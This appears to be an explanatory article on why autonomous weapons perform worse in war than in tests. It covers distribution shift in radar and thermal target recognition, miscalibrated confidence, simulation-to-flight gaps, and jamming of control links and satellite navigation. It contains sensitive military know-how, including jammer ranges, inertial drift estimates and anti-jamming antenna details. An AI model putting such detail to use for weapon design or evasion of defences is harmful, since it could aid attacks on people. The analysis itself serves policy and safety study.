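# How unpredictable and hostile environments degrade autonomous weapons

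## Autonomous weapons and the conditions they operate in

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Weapons that can work this way already exist, including some that shoot down rockets, search for enemy radars or guard borders. Their designers have to make assumptions in advance about what a target looks like to the weapon's sensors, what else may be nearby and how quickly things will move. A weapon's task environment is everything outside it that affects whether it does its task, including terrain, weather, radio signals, civilians, enemy forces and other machines. War is a difficult task environment because it varies a great deal from place to place and some of the people in it are trying to make the weapon fail.

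### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussion starts from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares the Red Cross's 2016 definition with eleven others from states and international bodies. The Red Cross definition requires autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

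Some other definitions are much stricter. The British one requires a system that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, objected that hardly any existing weapon could do this, so the definition would limit the debate to machines at some undetermined point in the future. They preferred the American test, although it covers a varied set of weapons, as three of their examples show.

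Israel's Iron Dome defends against short-range rockets. Operators set the area to protect in advance. The system detects a launch, tracks the rocket and fires an interceptor only if it calculates that the rocket threatens that area. An operator can in principle veto the shot but has only a split second to do so, so Amoroso and Tamburrini count Iron Dome as autonomous in practice. Brimstone, a British air-to-ground missile, counts as autonomous in one of its two modes. In fire-and-forget mode, users load it with targeting data, including the limits of a search area, and the missile finds and attacks armoured vehicles there by itself. In laser-guided mode, a person selects the vehicle. Users choose the mode for each attack, considering for instance whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby.

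The Super aEgis II is a stationary robotic sentry that the South Korean firm DoDAAM designed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It identifies and tracks intruders in both its supervised and unsupervised modes. It fires only on a human "go" command in the supervised mode but needs no command in the unsupervised mode, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon only when unsupervised.

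An interceptor that reacts to rockets and a gun that can fire at people thus fall into the same category. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even landmines arguably belong there. They treat the American test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for ethically troubling autonomy. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has proposed a narrower definition, which covers weapons complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what they will attack, and why, even when they function perfectly. This comes closer to what worries people, but it makes unpredictability part of the definition. Whether and when these weapons are unpredictable needs to be investigated, and the broader American test leaves that question open.

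### The working cycle

An autonomous weapon operates in a loop: it senses its surroundings, identifies what it has detected, decides whether to attack, acts, and reassesses. The steps up to the attack regroup the functions listed by the Red Cross. Reassessment matters for any weapon that can fire again or break off an attack. Each step works only under certain conditions, which are easy to overlook because they mostly hold on a test range.

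An autonomous weapon can locate a target only if the target emits or reflects a signal that the sensor can detect in the current weather and terrain, and if the signal comes from where it appears to. Iron Dome has an advantage because a rocket climbing into open sky has little to hide behind. A weapon that homes in on radar emissions depends on the enemy switching the radar on.

To identify targets, a weapon must measure features that distinguish them from everything else, and those features must still do so where the weapon is used, as they did during development. Recognising a shape is not enough, because the outline of an armoured vehicle doesn't show whether its crew is surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that when the targets are people, the law would require a machine to recognise postures and gestures from any angle, interpret emotional expressions, and reason in real time about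 whether somebody means to deceive.

The decision step applies criteria that people wrote before launch, so it depends on their reasons still holding at the moment of attack. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held an expert meeting on such failures in April 2016. A diagram based on that meeting, in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), includes two kinds of change after launch. The environment may change, or the context for using lethal force may change while the environment looks the same. A ceasefire would be an example of the second kind, because attacking a tank would become wrong even if no tank had moved.

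Acting depends on the scene staying the same between the decision and the impact. Reassessing depends on being able to see the effects of the attack and change something in response. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it finds a radar, then dives into it, destroying itself in its only attack. Its operators can reassess and stop launching more, though they may not be able to recall the ones already in the air. A reusable aircraft with several missiles could carry a mistaken identification from one attack to the next. Errors can also pass from step to step within the loop, because each step uses the output of the previous one. The decision step can therefore treat a false sensor reading as a confirmed target.

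### Five properties of task environments

How safely a designer can rely on all this depends on the environment, and five properties account for most of the difference between environments. The first is structure, meaning how few kinds of object and arrangement the weapon can meet and how regular they are. The second is how fast the environment changes, and the third is how much of what matters the weapon's sensors can detect. The fourth is whether other agents (people or machines that act for their own ends) are present, and the fifth is whether any of them are hostile. The table compares two weapons on each property, a warship's defence against incoming missiles on the open sea and a loitering weapon over an inhabited town.

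| Property | Ship's missile defence at sea | Loitering weapon over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | High: mostly empty air and water, few kinds of object | Low: buildings, vehicles and people in countless arrangements |
| Rate of change | Very fast during an attack, slow otherwise | Slower from second to second, but hours of change after launch |
| What sensors reveal | A good deal, though a low-flying missile may appear late | Little: walls hide people, and a radar-seeking sensor registers only emissions |
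| Other agents | Few: escorts, aircraft, some merchant shipping | Many: residents, soldiers of both sides, other drones |
| Hostile agents | Yes: the attacker picks the moment, the direction and the number of missiles | Yes: enemies can hide, mislead and move among civilians |

If the table is read as a ranking, the sea comes well ahead, and diplomacy has roughly followed the same order. Amoroso and Tamburrini observed in 2021 that nobody in international forums had challenged the autonomy of Iron Dome or of MANTIS, a comparable German defence against incoming projectiles. They thought Harpy NG, a newer version of Harpy, was much more troubling because it can fly over an area for up to nine hours, discriminates poorly, and may be overhead when civilians suddenly appear.

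The bottom row should temper the ranking, though, because both weapons face an enemy. The ship's structured setting is an advantage, but an enemy at sea will try to disrupt the regularities that make the ship's task look easy. Missile attacks are also so fast that a person has very little time to notice that something is wrong.

The properties also depend on the combination of weapon and place. HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes after launch. Harpy NG, a loitering weapon, flies for nine hours, 120 times as long. Its designers therefore have to correctly anticipate far more of what might happen during a flight over the same town.

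### Performance, robustness, predictability and control

People often confuse four properties that a weapon can have to different degrees. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2017 paper contains a hypothetical case that helps distinguish them, although its purpose there is to show how hard it is to assign blame when many people are involved. An autonomous aircraft has software to distinguish military buildings from civilian ones. In tests, the software fails to recognise civilian buildings with certain visual features in 5 per cent of cases. The manufacturer, wanting the sale, reports 0.5 per cent. The defence secretary hands the aircraft over without mentioning any failure rate, only urging great caution near civilian objects. A commander sends it over a thinly populated area, and it bombs a hospital.

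Performance is how often the weapon does what its users intended. Both missing targets and hitting the wrong things lower it. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those the weapon was designed and tested for. This aircraft performs well over countryside with very few of the buildings it attacks by mistake, but over a city full of them it makes many more wrong attacks, even though its software is the same.

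Predictability is how well users can say in advance what the weapon will do in a given use. The forged figure reduces predictability without changing performance. Someone who trusted it would expect the aircraft to misidentify one in 200 of these buildings, but it would misidentify ten. The correct figure would not have improved the aircraft's performance, but it would have given the commander good reason to keep it away from hospitals.

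Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the clearest account of control in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He divides effective control into two abilities. The first is predicting how the system will behave in its operating environment, including when it will fail. The second is correcting the system when it departs from what the operator intended. The commander in the story has no sound basis for prediction. A radio link and the power to halt the aircraft after its first wrong strike would restore some control, but performance, robustness and predictability would remain as poor as before. The amount of control depends on the level of human involvement, which ranges from approving each attack to having no link at all.

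Predictability is the property people most often treat as a fixed trait of the machine. British military doctrine has held that anyone who knows an automatic weapon's rules can foresee its outputs. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this in their 2021 article because the environment also shapes what a rule-following machine does, and knowing only the rules may mislead in settings such as urban warfare. This seems right even for simple machines, since someone could know every line of Harpy's code and still not know which radars will be transmitting on a given day.

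### The argument and its origins

The argument to examine is that good test results are weaker evidence of how an autonomous weapon will perform in war than they look, because war departs from the model of conditions that designers build and test against. The setting changes, the enemy works to defeat the weapon, other autonomous systems react to it, and attackers can get at its software. Any of these can lower performance, and nobody can list every such departure beforehand, so users will sometimes not know that they have left the conditions in which the weapon works.

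In *On banning autonomous weapons systems* (2016), the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini argued that a variety of "environmental and internal control factors" keep present and foreseeable robots from meeting two requirements of the laws of war: discrimination, which means attacking only legitimate targets, and proportionality, which rules out civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. He concluded that states should suspend development and deployment at least until the technology matures. This argument depends on the state of robotics, so better robots could invalidate it. Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded this a year later, writing that failure to comply with the law today may be temporary and cannot by itself support an unconditional ban.

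Better technology is less likely to make Scharre's argument obsolete, because he assumes from the start that the weapon performs its basic functions lawfully under most operating conditions. He admits that this assumption is contestable but thinks it already holds in some limited cases, such as attacks on military vehicles or undersea operations with no civilians present. He then asks what happens in the remaining conditions. He argues that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely nearly all the time, so it is a misunderstanding to call them unpredictable across the board. But nobody can verify their behaviour in every condition, which leaves operators unsure where the failures begin. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment, whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the line,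 but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

Scharre and UNIDIR both base part of their case on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are rare in any one year but inevitable over a long enough time in systems with many hidden interactions and little slack between the parts. UNIDIR added that a failed weapon may keep functioning, but "in a very altered way". In 2017 UNIDIR took up software attack in a companion paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and cyber operations*, which noted that international talks had concentrated on conventional weapons and largely left out other technologies. Concerns about cyber-attack and about machines reacting to machines date back at least to a 2015 memorandum for diplomats by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

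These sources are less independent than their number suggests. Scharre took part in the April 2016 meeting behind UNIDIR's paper and had earlier thanked one of the institute's researchers for comments on his own report. UNIDIR also took its definition of failure from the same American directive that supplies the definition of autonomy. Much of Scharre's evidence comes from machines other than autonomous weapons, including an airliner and a nuclear reactor, so in 2016 the argument was plausible but rested mainly on analogy.

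Its best-known opponent is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that machines might eventually respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't need to protect themselves and don't feel fear or anger. Scharre doesn't dispute that people make terrible mistakes in war, but he replies that machines make different ones. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same error at the same time, whereas a flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every copy. Each weapon could therefore fail less often than a soldier, yet a failure could still cause a worse disaster.

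How much the remaining conditions matter also depends on how far a weapon can roam. Scharre shows this by imagining several weapons with the same seeker, which tends to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. In HARM, this fault would cause harm only if a wrong object lay within the seeker's narrow view during the short time it is active. The original Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it would be more likely to encounter a wrong object, although each munition could still hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with a full load of missiles could make one wrong attack after another until it ran out of ammunition.

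## How performance falls in unfamiliar conditions

An autonomous weapon can perform worse in the field than in tests even if nobody interferes with it. It may have learned to recognise vehicles on grassland but have to find them in a town or in snow. A difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use is called a distribution shift. Researchers have mostly measured its effects on the identification step of the working cycle, because they can test a recogniser on stored images without building a weapon.

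### Why a low test error does not limit the error in use

A recogniser is a program that takes an image or other sensor data, $x$, and returns a label, $f(x)$, such as "tank" or "bus". Call the correct label $y$. The test distribution, $P$, describes how often each combination of image and correct label turns up in testing. The expected error under $P$ is the probability that the recogniser mislabels a case drawn from it:

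$$R_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x)\neq y]$$

The expected error in use, $R_Q$, is defined the same way, but with cases drawn from $Q$, the distribution the weapon encounters. The commander needs to know $R_Q$, but a test estimates $R_P$.

Expected error in testing and in the field can differ greatly, because each kind of scene affects it in proportion to how common that scene is. Suppose desert scenes make up 0.1% of the test cases and the recogniser gets them all wrong. This flaw adds only 0.1 percentage points to the test error. If half the scenes in a later campaign are desert, the same flaw produces an error of at least 50%, with no change to the software. If the test contained no desert scenes, the flaw would not affect its result at all. A larger test drawn from the same distribution would only measure the expected test error, $R_P$, more precisely.

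$R_Q$ can exceed $R_P$ by no more than the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of cases. In the desert example, that gap is at least 49.9 percentage points, so the limit still allows a large difference. Planners would also need to know $Q$ in advance to use the limit, and they rarely do in war.

Testing a weapon in only one environment can worsen its performance in others. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that learns from data on many climates but is field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Engineers adjust it until it does well there, which may worsen its performance in tropical settings that its training data had covered. This is an argument from a position paper, but overfitting, or fitting one set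 of data at the expense of others, is well known in machine learning.

### Changed inputs, changed frequencies and unknown objects

In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the correct labels alone. For example, snow changes how a tank looks, but the correct label is still "tank", and a well-trained recogniser may cope with the change. Semantic shift changes the labels themselves, as when a new type of vehicle appears that belongs to none of the training categories. They consider semantic shift more dangerous because it invalidates the rules that the system learned. The ceasefire discussed earlier also fits this category, because it changes the correct decision.

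Targets can also become rarer or more common while every object keeps its usual appearance and label, and this can greatly change the share of a recogniser's alarms that are correct. For example, a recogniser might detect 95% of targets and wrongly flag 2% of other objects. On a test range where 10% of objects are targets, 10,000 objects include 1,000 targets and 9,000 other objects. The recogniser would raise 950 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for an area where only 1% of objects are targets, first with the same false-alarm rate and then with double that rate, as might happen if the local vehicles looked more like the targets.

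| Conditions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Objects mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% targets, 2% of other objects flagged | 950 | 180 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 1% targets, 2% of other objects flagged | 95 | 198 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 1% targets, 4% of other objects flagged | 95 | 396 | 19% | 4.0% |

A weapon that attacked on every alarm would attack the wrong thing about one time in six in the first case, two times in three in the second and four times in five in the third. The expected error, shown in the last column, falls slightly between the first two cases because most objects are not targets and the recogniser usually classifies those correctly. A single error rate can therefore stay steady or even improve while most of the weapon's attacks become mistakes.

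Users who knew the new share of targets could do this calculation beforehand and decide not to launch. But to learn that the false-alarm rate had doubled, someone would have to measure it on data from the area, because the rate depends on how the recogniser responds to local objects.

### Radar recognition in new scenes

Some of the clearest measurements of these losses come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition models on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles in a flat, grassy setting. Modern networks label about 99% of them correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a more varied dataset of the same name, with drone-mounted radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When the training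 and test images came from the same mixture of scenes, the best of ten models scored 96.4%. When the models were trained only on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from a city, a factory site and woodland, that same model scored 19.5% and the highest score among the ten was 33.6%.

Part of that drop may be due to less training data, since the second test also had fewer than a third as many training images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, allows a fairer comparison because it scores the same trained network in both settings. The network correctly labelled 96.8% of held-back images from its training scenes and 22.8% of images from new scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%. Near-duplicate views of the same vehicle in the dataset may somewhat inflate the higher figure, but that seems unlikely to explain most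 of the 74-point gap.

Shaya then looked for the cause by blanking out parts of the images and retraining. A network trained on only the backgrounds identified the right vehicle 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, but 6.9% of the time in new scenes. It had evidently learned which surroundings went with which vehicle. MSTAR has the same weakness, since a 16-pixel frame around the edge of the picture was enough for 73.3% accuracy.

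Removing the background from the images raised accuracy in new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. So the background was misleading the network, but it accounts for only a small part of the loss. *ATRNet-STAR* suggests that another part comes from buildings, which hide or shade vehicles, and from trees, whose echoes overlap with the vehicles' own. Pretraining on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more heavily than a network pretrained on photographs, and scored 16.8% in new scenes in Shaya's test.

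Accuracy also falls sharply as the viewing angle moves away from those used in training. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that when networks were trained only on images taken looking down at 15 degrees, the best one scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles. Average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, while networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though adding more images at every angle might help.

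Some changes did much less damage. The best network in *ATRNet-STAR* still scored about 89% in a radar frequency band that was absent from training. Unfamiliar conditions therefore do not always ruin a recogniser, but people cannot easily guess which ones will. An analyst who can recognise a truck from the front can usually recognise it from a steeper angle, and would hardly expect the steeper angle to do more harm than a different radar frequency.

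### Cameras, terrain and weather

Studies of thermal and ordinary cameras also find weak results in new settings, but they less often isolate how much the new setting lowered performance. Many report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained vehicle detectors on thermal images from three drone datasets and tested them on two others. The detectors scored 50.8 on the dataset that more closely resembled the training images and 25.6 on the other, which was filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, so vehicles appeared larger and from a different angle.

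The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, then used generative AI to turn ordinary photographs from the two new datasets into artificial thermal images, and added them to the training data. This raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4, still lower than those from training on real thermal images from the same datasets. The method is useful for a planned deployment, but it cannot prepare a weapon for an unexpected location because it requires photographs of the new setting beforehand.

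A change from visible light to heat can be more drastic than a change of radar band. In *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025), a drone detector trained on visible-light images scored 42.9 on thermal images, while one trained on thermal images scored 99.5. But the visible-light training images also showed drones mostly from the front and from ground level, whereas the test images were taken from above. The second detector also had the advantage of training on the same partly synthetic dataset that the test images came from. The 57-point difference therefore reflects several changes and overstates the effect of the sensor alone.

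*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, compared detectors on three thermal datasets of drones in flight, the kind of target an automatic air defence has to find. Even the best combination of detector and training data missed over 40% of the drones. Misses were more common when the drone was very small, flew in front of a cluttered urban background, or was close in temperature to whatever was behind it. The choice of training data mattered more than the size or generation of the detector, which suggests that buying a newer model would not solve the problem by itself.

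Military vehicles are a harder case because there are few public images of them. TNO and partners including the arms manufacturers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt filmed people and vehicles, among them T-72 tanks, in France and in snowy parts of Norway. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on this footage. The best detector scored 29.3. Further training on civilian drone footage from China raised its score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8, but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9.

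These figures show how badly civilian detectors can perform on military scenes. Because the study has no detector trained on the military footage for comparison, it can't show how much of their performance they lost in the change from civilian scenes. The scoring was also harsh on some detectors that found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box they drew. This could count as a failure, even though the omission might not matter to a commander.

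Bad weather can cancel the benefit of specialised training. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) adapted a general image model to distinguish 18 types of military vehicle. They kept the model's visual part fixed and trained only a final layer, which raised accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. They then imitated snow by covering more and more of each picture with small grey dots. Averaged over all levels of cover, the original model kept 54% of its accuracy on clear pictures and the specialised one kept 36%. This works out to average accuracies of about 30% and 32%, so almost the whole 32-point gain disappeared. Training the entire model preserved somewhat more accuracy. However, grey dots are a crude imitation of snow, and the researchers ran each evaluation only once.

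There is less evidence from real bad weather. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes research on fog in aerial images as limited, and cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images first. *SULAND v2* (2026), which concerns detecting surface landmines from drones and ground robots, similarly notes that very few studies have tested detectors on sites unlike those in training, even though sites can differ in soil, vegetation, shadows, slope and season.

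### Why confidence may not fall with accuracy

These losses would matter less if a recogniser's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did, because the weapon could then hold its fire. Recognisers usually give each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 80% of labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of work on moving detectors between settings, detectors often lose this calibration under distribution shift. Scores can become too high or too low, and the size of the error can vary with the object's type and its size in the picture.

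The reason lies in how networks compute the score. A typical classifier gives each known label a number that reflects how strongly the image shows the features that went with that label in training, then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. This calculation doesn't measure how different the image is from the training data. If a network has learned to associate a background texture with one kind of truck, a similar texture elsewhere can produce a high score for that truck. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) found overconfident mistakes of this sort, based on misleading patterns in the images. An object of an unknown kind causes a further problem, because the scores for the known labels must still add up to 1.

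In one of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on images of 30 types of vehicle taken at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types taken only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, it recognised 9.0% of the images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees. The network seems to have learned that any image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30. It labelled 68.6% of the images of those 30 types correctly, so a user could easily have thought it competent at that angle. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the experiment recorded only the top-scoring label, not its score.

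Engineers can adjust a detector's confidence scores after training by comparing them with results on labelled images, which usually come from familiar conditions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that methods relying on such images overestimate accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Better scores also would not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues improved the scores of detectors on foggy street scenes, but the detectors still located objects less accurately than in clear air. It also describes a detector that Oksuz and colleagues applied to a new driving dataset, where most of its errors were missed objects. A weapon that missed an object in this way would report no detection, and therefore no score that anyone could question.

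Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes wrong when targets become rarer. In the worked example, an alarm that had an 84% chance of being correct on the test range has a 32% chance in the new area, although the image and the network's calculation could be identical. Users can correct for this if they know how common targets are.

A separate program can look for unfamiliar inputs and warn that the recogniser may not handle them reliably. Flehmig and colleagues recommend such monitoring but note that it must clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar data. A monitor that flags every change in appearance will raise many warnings about inputs the system can handle. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest a warning when a system nears the edge of the conditions it was designed for, but concede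 that this edge may be hard to detect.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Simulation appeals to developers because software can fight thousands of battles without destroying anything. But it also creates its own distribution shift, because a simulator includes only what its builders put into it. A well-known example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2020. Eight teams entered software agents that flew simulated F-16s and fought at close range with guns only. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced air force F-16 pilot 5–0.

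The simulator gave the agents exact information about both aircraft, including position and speed. They did not have to find the opponent with a radar or camera, whereas the pilot had to keep it in sight through a virtual-reality headset. The contest therefore tested decisions and manoeuvres but left out most of the sensing and identification that a real weapon must do. Heron's agent also favoured head-on gun attacks at very short range. Air force training rules forbid these attacks because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in the simulator could not kill anyone.

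DARPA moved on to real flights in December 2022 with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly with safety pilots on board. DARPA reported that these first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That September, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. The software now had to follow safety rules that protected real people. The safety pilots did not need to take over during the dogfights.

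This considerable achievement suggests that developers can overcome differences between simulation and flight if they can test, revise the software and test again. It does not show how much performance the software lost at first. DARPA did not announce who won the real dogfights, so there is no result to compare with the 5–0 score. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of the loss, because some changes may have added functions or safety limits. The opponent was also a colleague flying to an agreed plan, in an aircraft type the developers knew well.

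### Failed trials at sea

Accidents in trials are useful evidence only when someone establishes their cause. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two uncrewed boats had collided in a US Navy test off California the month before. One had stalled, and the other ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. In another test some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

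A person with knowledge of both events told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused them, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside. The causes remain unconfirmed because this account comes from an unnamed person rather than a published investigation. If the account is right, the boats failed because separately built parts did not work together properly, rather than because the sea looked different from their training data, so better training data for their sensors would not have fixed the problem.

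## Jamming, false signals and decoys

The trees and camera angles that confused the recognisers discussed so far did so by accident. In war, an enemy can make such changes deliberately and choose the most harmful ones. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 UNIDIR report, therefore separates failures that come from the limits of AI itself from deliberate attacks on it. Some attackers break into a weapon's software or corrupt its training data, but an enemy can also degrade a weapon from outside by interfering with the signals it receives or altering the scene in front of its sensors.

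### Loss of the control link

Jamming means drowning out a signal that a system needs, such as the radio link to its operator. In open air, radio signals weaken roughly with the square of distance, so a jammer's position matters as much as its power. If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 300 metres from a jammer next to the target, and both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone about 1,100 times as strongly as the operator's.

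Much of the evidence comes from first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment to a range of 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. A vehicle moving at 64 km/h would travel about 190 metres in that time, so a drone that only held its last heading after being jammed would probably miss.

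Jamming the link to an FPV drone can stop nearly its whole working cycle, because its pilot identifies the target, decides to attack and steers. An autonomous weapon can do all of this without the link. Jamming mainly impairs reassessment, because the weapon's users can no longer call it off or tell it about changes such as a ceasefire.

A weapon can easily detect that its link has failed. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, shows the pilot the signal strength and signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The mode doesn't help much against a moving target with its own jammer.

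The cause of lost radio contact is hard to identify. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and friendly jammers can disrupt them. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. A weapon that switched to choosing its own targets whenever it lost contact could therefore do so because of a hill or a friendly jammer.

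Better radios can sometimes preserve the link. The American firm Skydio sent Ukraine an early drone that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming often cut its communications. The V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from another American firm, Shield AI, changed frequencies rapidly and used more powerful links. It later passed a trial against seven powerful jammers, but by then it also carried software that could estimate its position without satellite navigation.

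### Loss of satellite navigation

Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km away, so their signals are very weak when they reach a weapon and are easy to jam. A jammed weapon loses its position measurement and may search the wrong area or fly to the wrong coordinates, even if its recogniser works perfectly. The problem is at least obvious when the receiver cannot produce a position at all.

Most drones also carry inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to estimate speed, then adds up the speeds to estimate position, so a small constant error grows at each stage. For flights of several minutes, the position error along one direction is approximately

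$$e(t)\approx e_0+v_0t+\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2+\tfrac{1}{6}g\omega t^3$$

Here $t$ is the time since the last reliable position, $e_0$ and $v_0$ are the errors in position and speed at that moment, $b$ is the constant accelerometer error, $\omega$ is the constant gyroscope error, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The last term arises because a gyroscope error gradually tilts the software's estimate of which way is down, so the software counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

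The table is based on assumed errors of 0.01 metres per second squared for the accelerometer, about a thousandth of gravity, and one degree per hour for the gyroscope. These values are illustrative, not measurements of a particular drone.

| Time without a reliable position | Error from accelerometer | Error from gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | less than 0.01 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 1.7 m |
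| 5 minutes | 450 m | 210 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 1,700 m |

Inertial sensors are therefore accurate enough to guide a drone across a small jammed zone, but not to a distant target. CSIS describes a strip of electronic warfare systems 60 km wide along the Russian border, which Ukrainian long-range drones have to cross. At 150 km/h the crossing would take 24 minutes, and a drone with the sensors assumed here could be many kilometres off course by the end of it.

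Cameras can limit this growth in two ways. Visual odometry compares successive images to estimate how far the drone has moved over the ground. Its error grows mainly with distance, so a drone that misjudged distance by 1% would be 600 metres out after 60 km. Map-matching compares the camera image with stored satellite pictures or terrain data to find the drone's location, and each correct match removes the accumulated error. If a drone found a match every minute and corrected both its position and its speed, the accelerometer in the table would add only about 18 metres of error between matches. According to CSIS, long-range Ukrainian drones use map-matching along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints.

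Visual navigation works only if the camera can pick out enough features. Skydio's system was at first limited to heights below 30 metres for this reason, though the company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Snow, fog and darkness can hide features, and shelling can destroy them, so a drone that uses visual navigation to withstand jamming is exposed to the distribution shifts described in the previous section. A wrong match would be especially harmful if the software accepted it as a reliable position.

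Engineers can also protect the satellite receiver. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals so that it receives very little from the direction of a jammer, and more elements let it suppress more jammers at once. Russian forces fit such antennas to guided bombs. *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reports that the antennas grew from four elements to eight by March 2024 and twelve by April 2025. Ukrainian intelligence reports that mass production of a 16-element version has begun.

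The article describes how journalists at Texty.org.ua tried to measure the result from satellite photographs. They assumed that most of the bombs' targets lay outside open fields, so accurate bombs should leave more craters outside fields than randomly scattered ones would. In one area in June 2025, they counted 704 craters, including 285 outside fields. They would have expected 218 outside fields if the impacts were random, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3. In another area from May to July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

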